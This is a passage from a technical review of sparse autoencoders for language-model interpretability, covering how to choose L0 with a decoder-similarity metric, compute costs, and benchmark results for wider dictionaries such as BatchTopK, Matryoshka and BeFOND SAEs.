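c_dec = average of |cos(W_dec,i, W_dec,j)| over all pairs i < j

To choose L0, a researcher trains SAEs at several values and picks the one with the lowest c_dec. In the toy experiments, this was the true L0.

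The curves were less clear on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell, c_dec stayed low until L0 reached about 200, then rose sharply. Sparse probing scores also peaked near an L0 of 200. But on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range above that point, so it could rule out a low L0 but not identify the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec alongside other evaluations.

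Most published SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100. Every SAE in Gemma Scope 2 also has a target below 200.

The search brings back some of the repeated runs that TopK was supposed to remove. Running it on a small SAE is risky because the right L0 rises with dictionary width. In the experiment with 50 features, an SAE with 25 latents worked best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Calculating c_dec takes much less compute, and would take about 20 seconds on one accelerator for the worked example. The published code would have to be changed to work in blocks, because holding all the overlaps at once would need 4 TiB of memory.

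There is a strong case against a very low L0, but a weaker one for a single correct value. Testing the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues suggested 50 to 150, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated 200 to 250. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since people often find latents easier to understand at low L0. The theory also assumes that every feature is a direction, and the experiments cover only a few layers of two small models.

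Saving compute is a poor reason to keep L0 low. Raising k from 64 to 200 in the worked example would increase the sparse decoder's time from about 1.4 to 4.5 milliseconds and the selection table's size from 2 to about 6 MiB. The encoder's time would not change.

### Whether wider dictionaries repay their cost

Karvonen and colleagues found that widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction, measured by loss recovered, and automated interpretability scores for every design. But absorption became worse, slightly for Matryoshka and more for the others. They suspect that wide dictionaries split general features into narrow ones. Every SAE was trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones also used more compute.

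The clearest recent test covers SAEs with up to 524,288 latents. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues compared their own design, BeFOND, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that they trained in October 2026 on 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of classifying text from one latent, averaged over 113 tasks.

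| Latents | BatchTopK, probing | Matryoshka, probing | BeFOND, probing | BatchTopK, RAVEL | Matryoshka, RAVEL | BeFOND, RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| 65,536 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| 131,072 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.785 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| 524,288 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.827 |

Giving a BatchTopK SAE 32 times as many latents multiplies its weight memory and encoder arithmetic by 32. This increase raised probing accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the RAVEL score by 1.9, but going beyond 131,072 latents added nothing to these gains. The best L0 for probing doubled from 400 to 800, which fits the argument that wide SAEs need a higher L0.

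Fifty million tokens may be too few for such a wide dictionary, since Koriagin and colleagues recommended at least 160 million distinct activations for 128,000 latents. But more data doesn't seem to be enough. Vafaii and colleagues also scored a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with 524,288 latents, which Google had trained on 8 billion tokens. It reached 0.774 on probing and 0.756 on RAVEL, almost the same as BatchTopK, though it also differed in design, L0 and data preparation. Goodfire found similarly flat probing scores across widths in its study of low precision.

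BeFOND kept improving, which suggests that the extra latents can be useful and that current training methods waste them. It replaces the encoder with an estimate of which latents are active, which it revises several times. During these revisions, latents that already account for part of the input suppress others with overlapping directions. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap, an encoder with one dot product per latent generally can't calculate the exact probability that a feature is present. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, because it compares each latent with all the others.

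BeFOND also changes the decoder's update rule to largely correct for how often each latent is active. With ordinary gradients, a latent that is active half as often learns about half as fast. This is a particular problem for wide dictionaries because most of their additional latents are rare. The correction seems to matter as much as the repeated estimates, since a baseline that also revised its estimates but trained the decoder with Adam scored only 0.751 on probing at the largest width.

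The improvement takes a lot of compute. Each revision has to combine all the latents' directions and compare the result with every latent again, which takes about two dense products. Vafaii and colleagues use ten revisions for evaluation and an average of 16 in training. Ten revisions would take about 20 dense products, while an ordinary SAE with sparse kernels needs one per training step. BeFOND uses far fewer tokens, but a fair comparison would hold total compute equal, and nobody has published one.

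A wider dictionary may be useful even if it doesn't raise the average benchmark score. Researchers test concepts for which they have labelled examples, and a dictionary with 16,000 latents may already contain most of those. Wider dictionaries are meant to find rarer concepts, which these tests hardly cover, so a researcher who needs one rare feature might benefit from a million latents.

At Google DeepMind, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but they trained million-latent SAEs only for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

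The six Gemma Scope 2 authors have become less excited about improving SAEs. They all also signed Smith and colleagues' March 2025 report, whose title refers to negative results on practical tasks and a lower priority for SAE research. As Chanin notes, other studies had found that simple supervised methods beat SAEs at classifying text and steering models. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind now grounds its work in measurable tasks on current models. This change of priorities concerns SAEs of every size, so it is weak evidence about any particular dictionary width.
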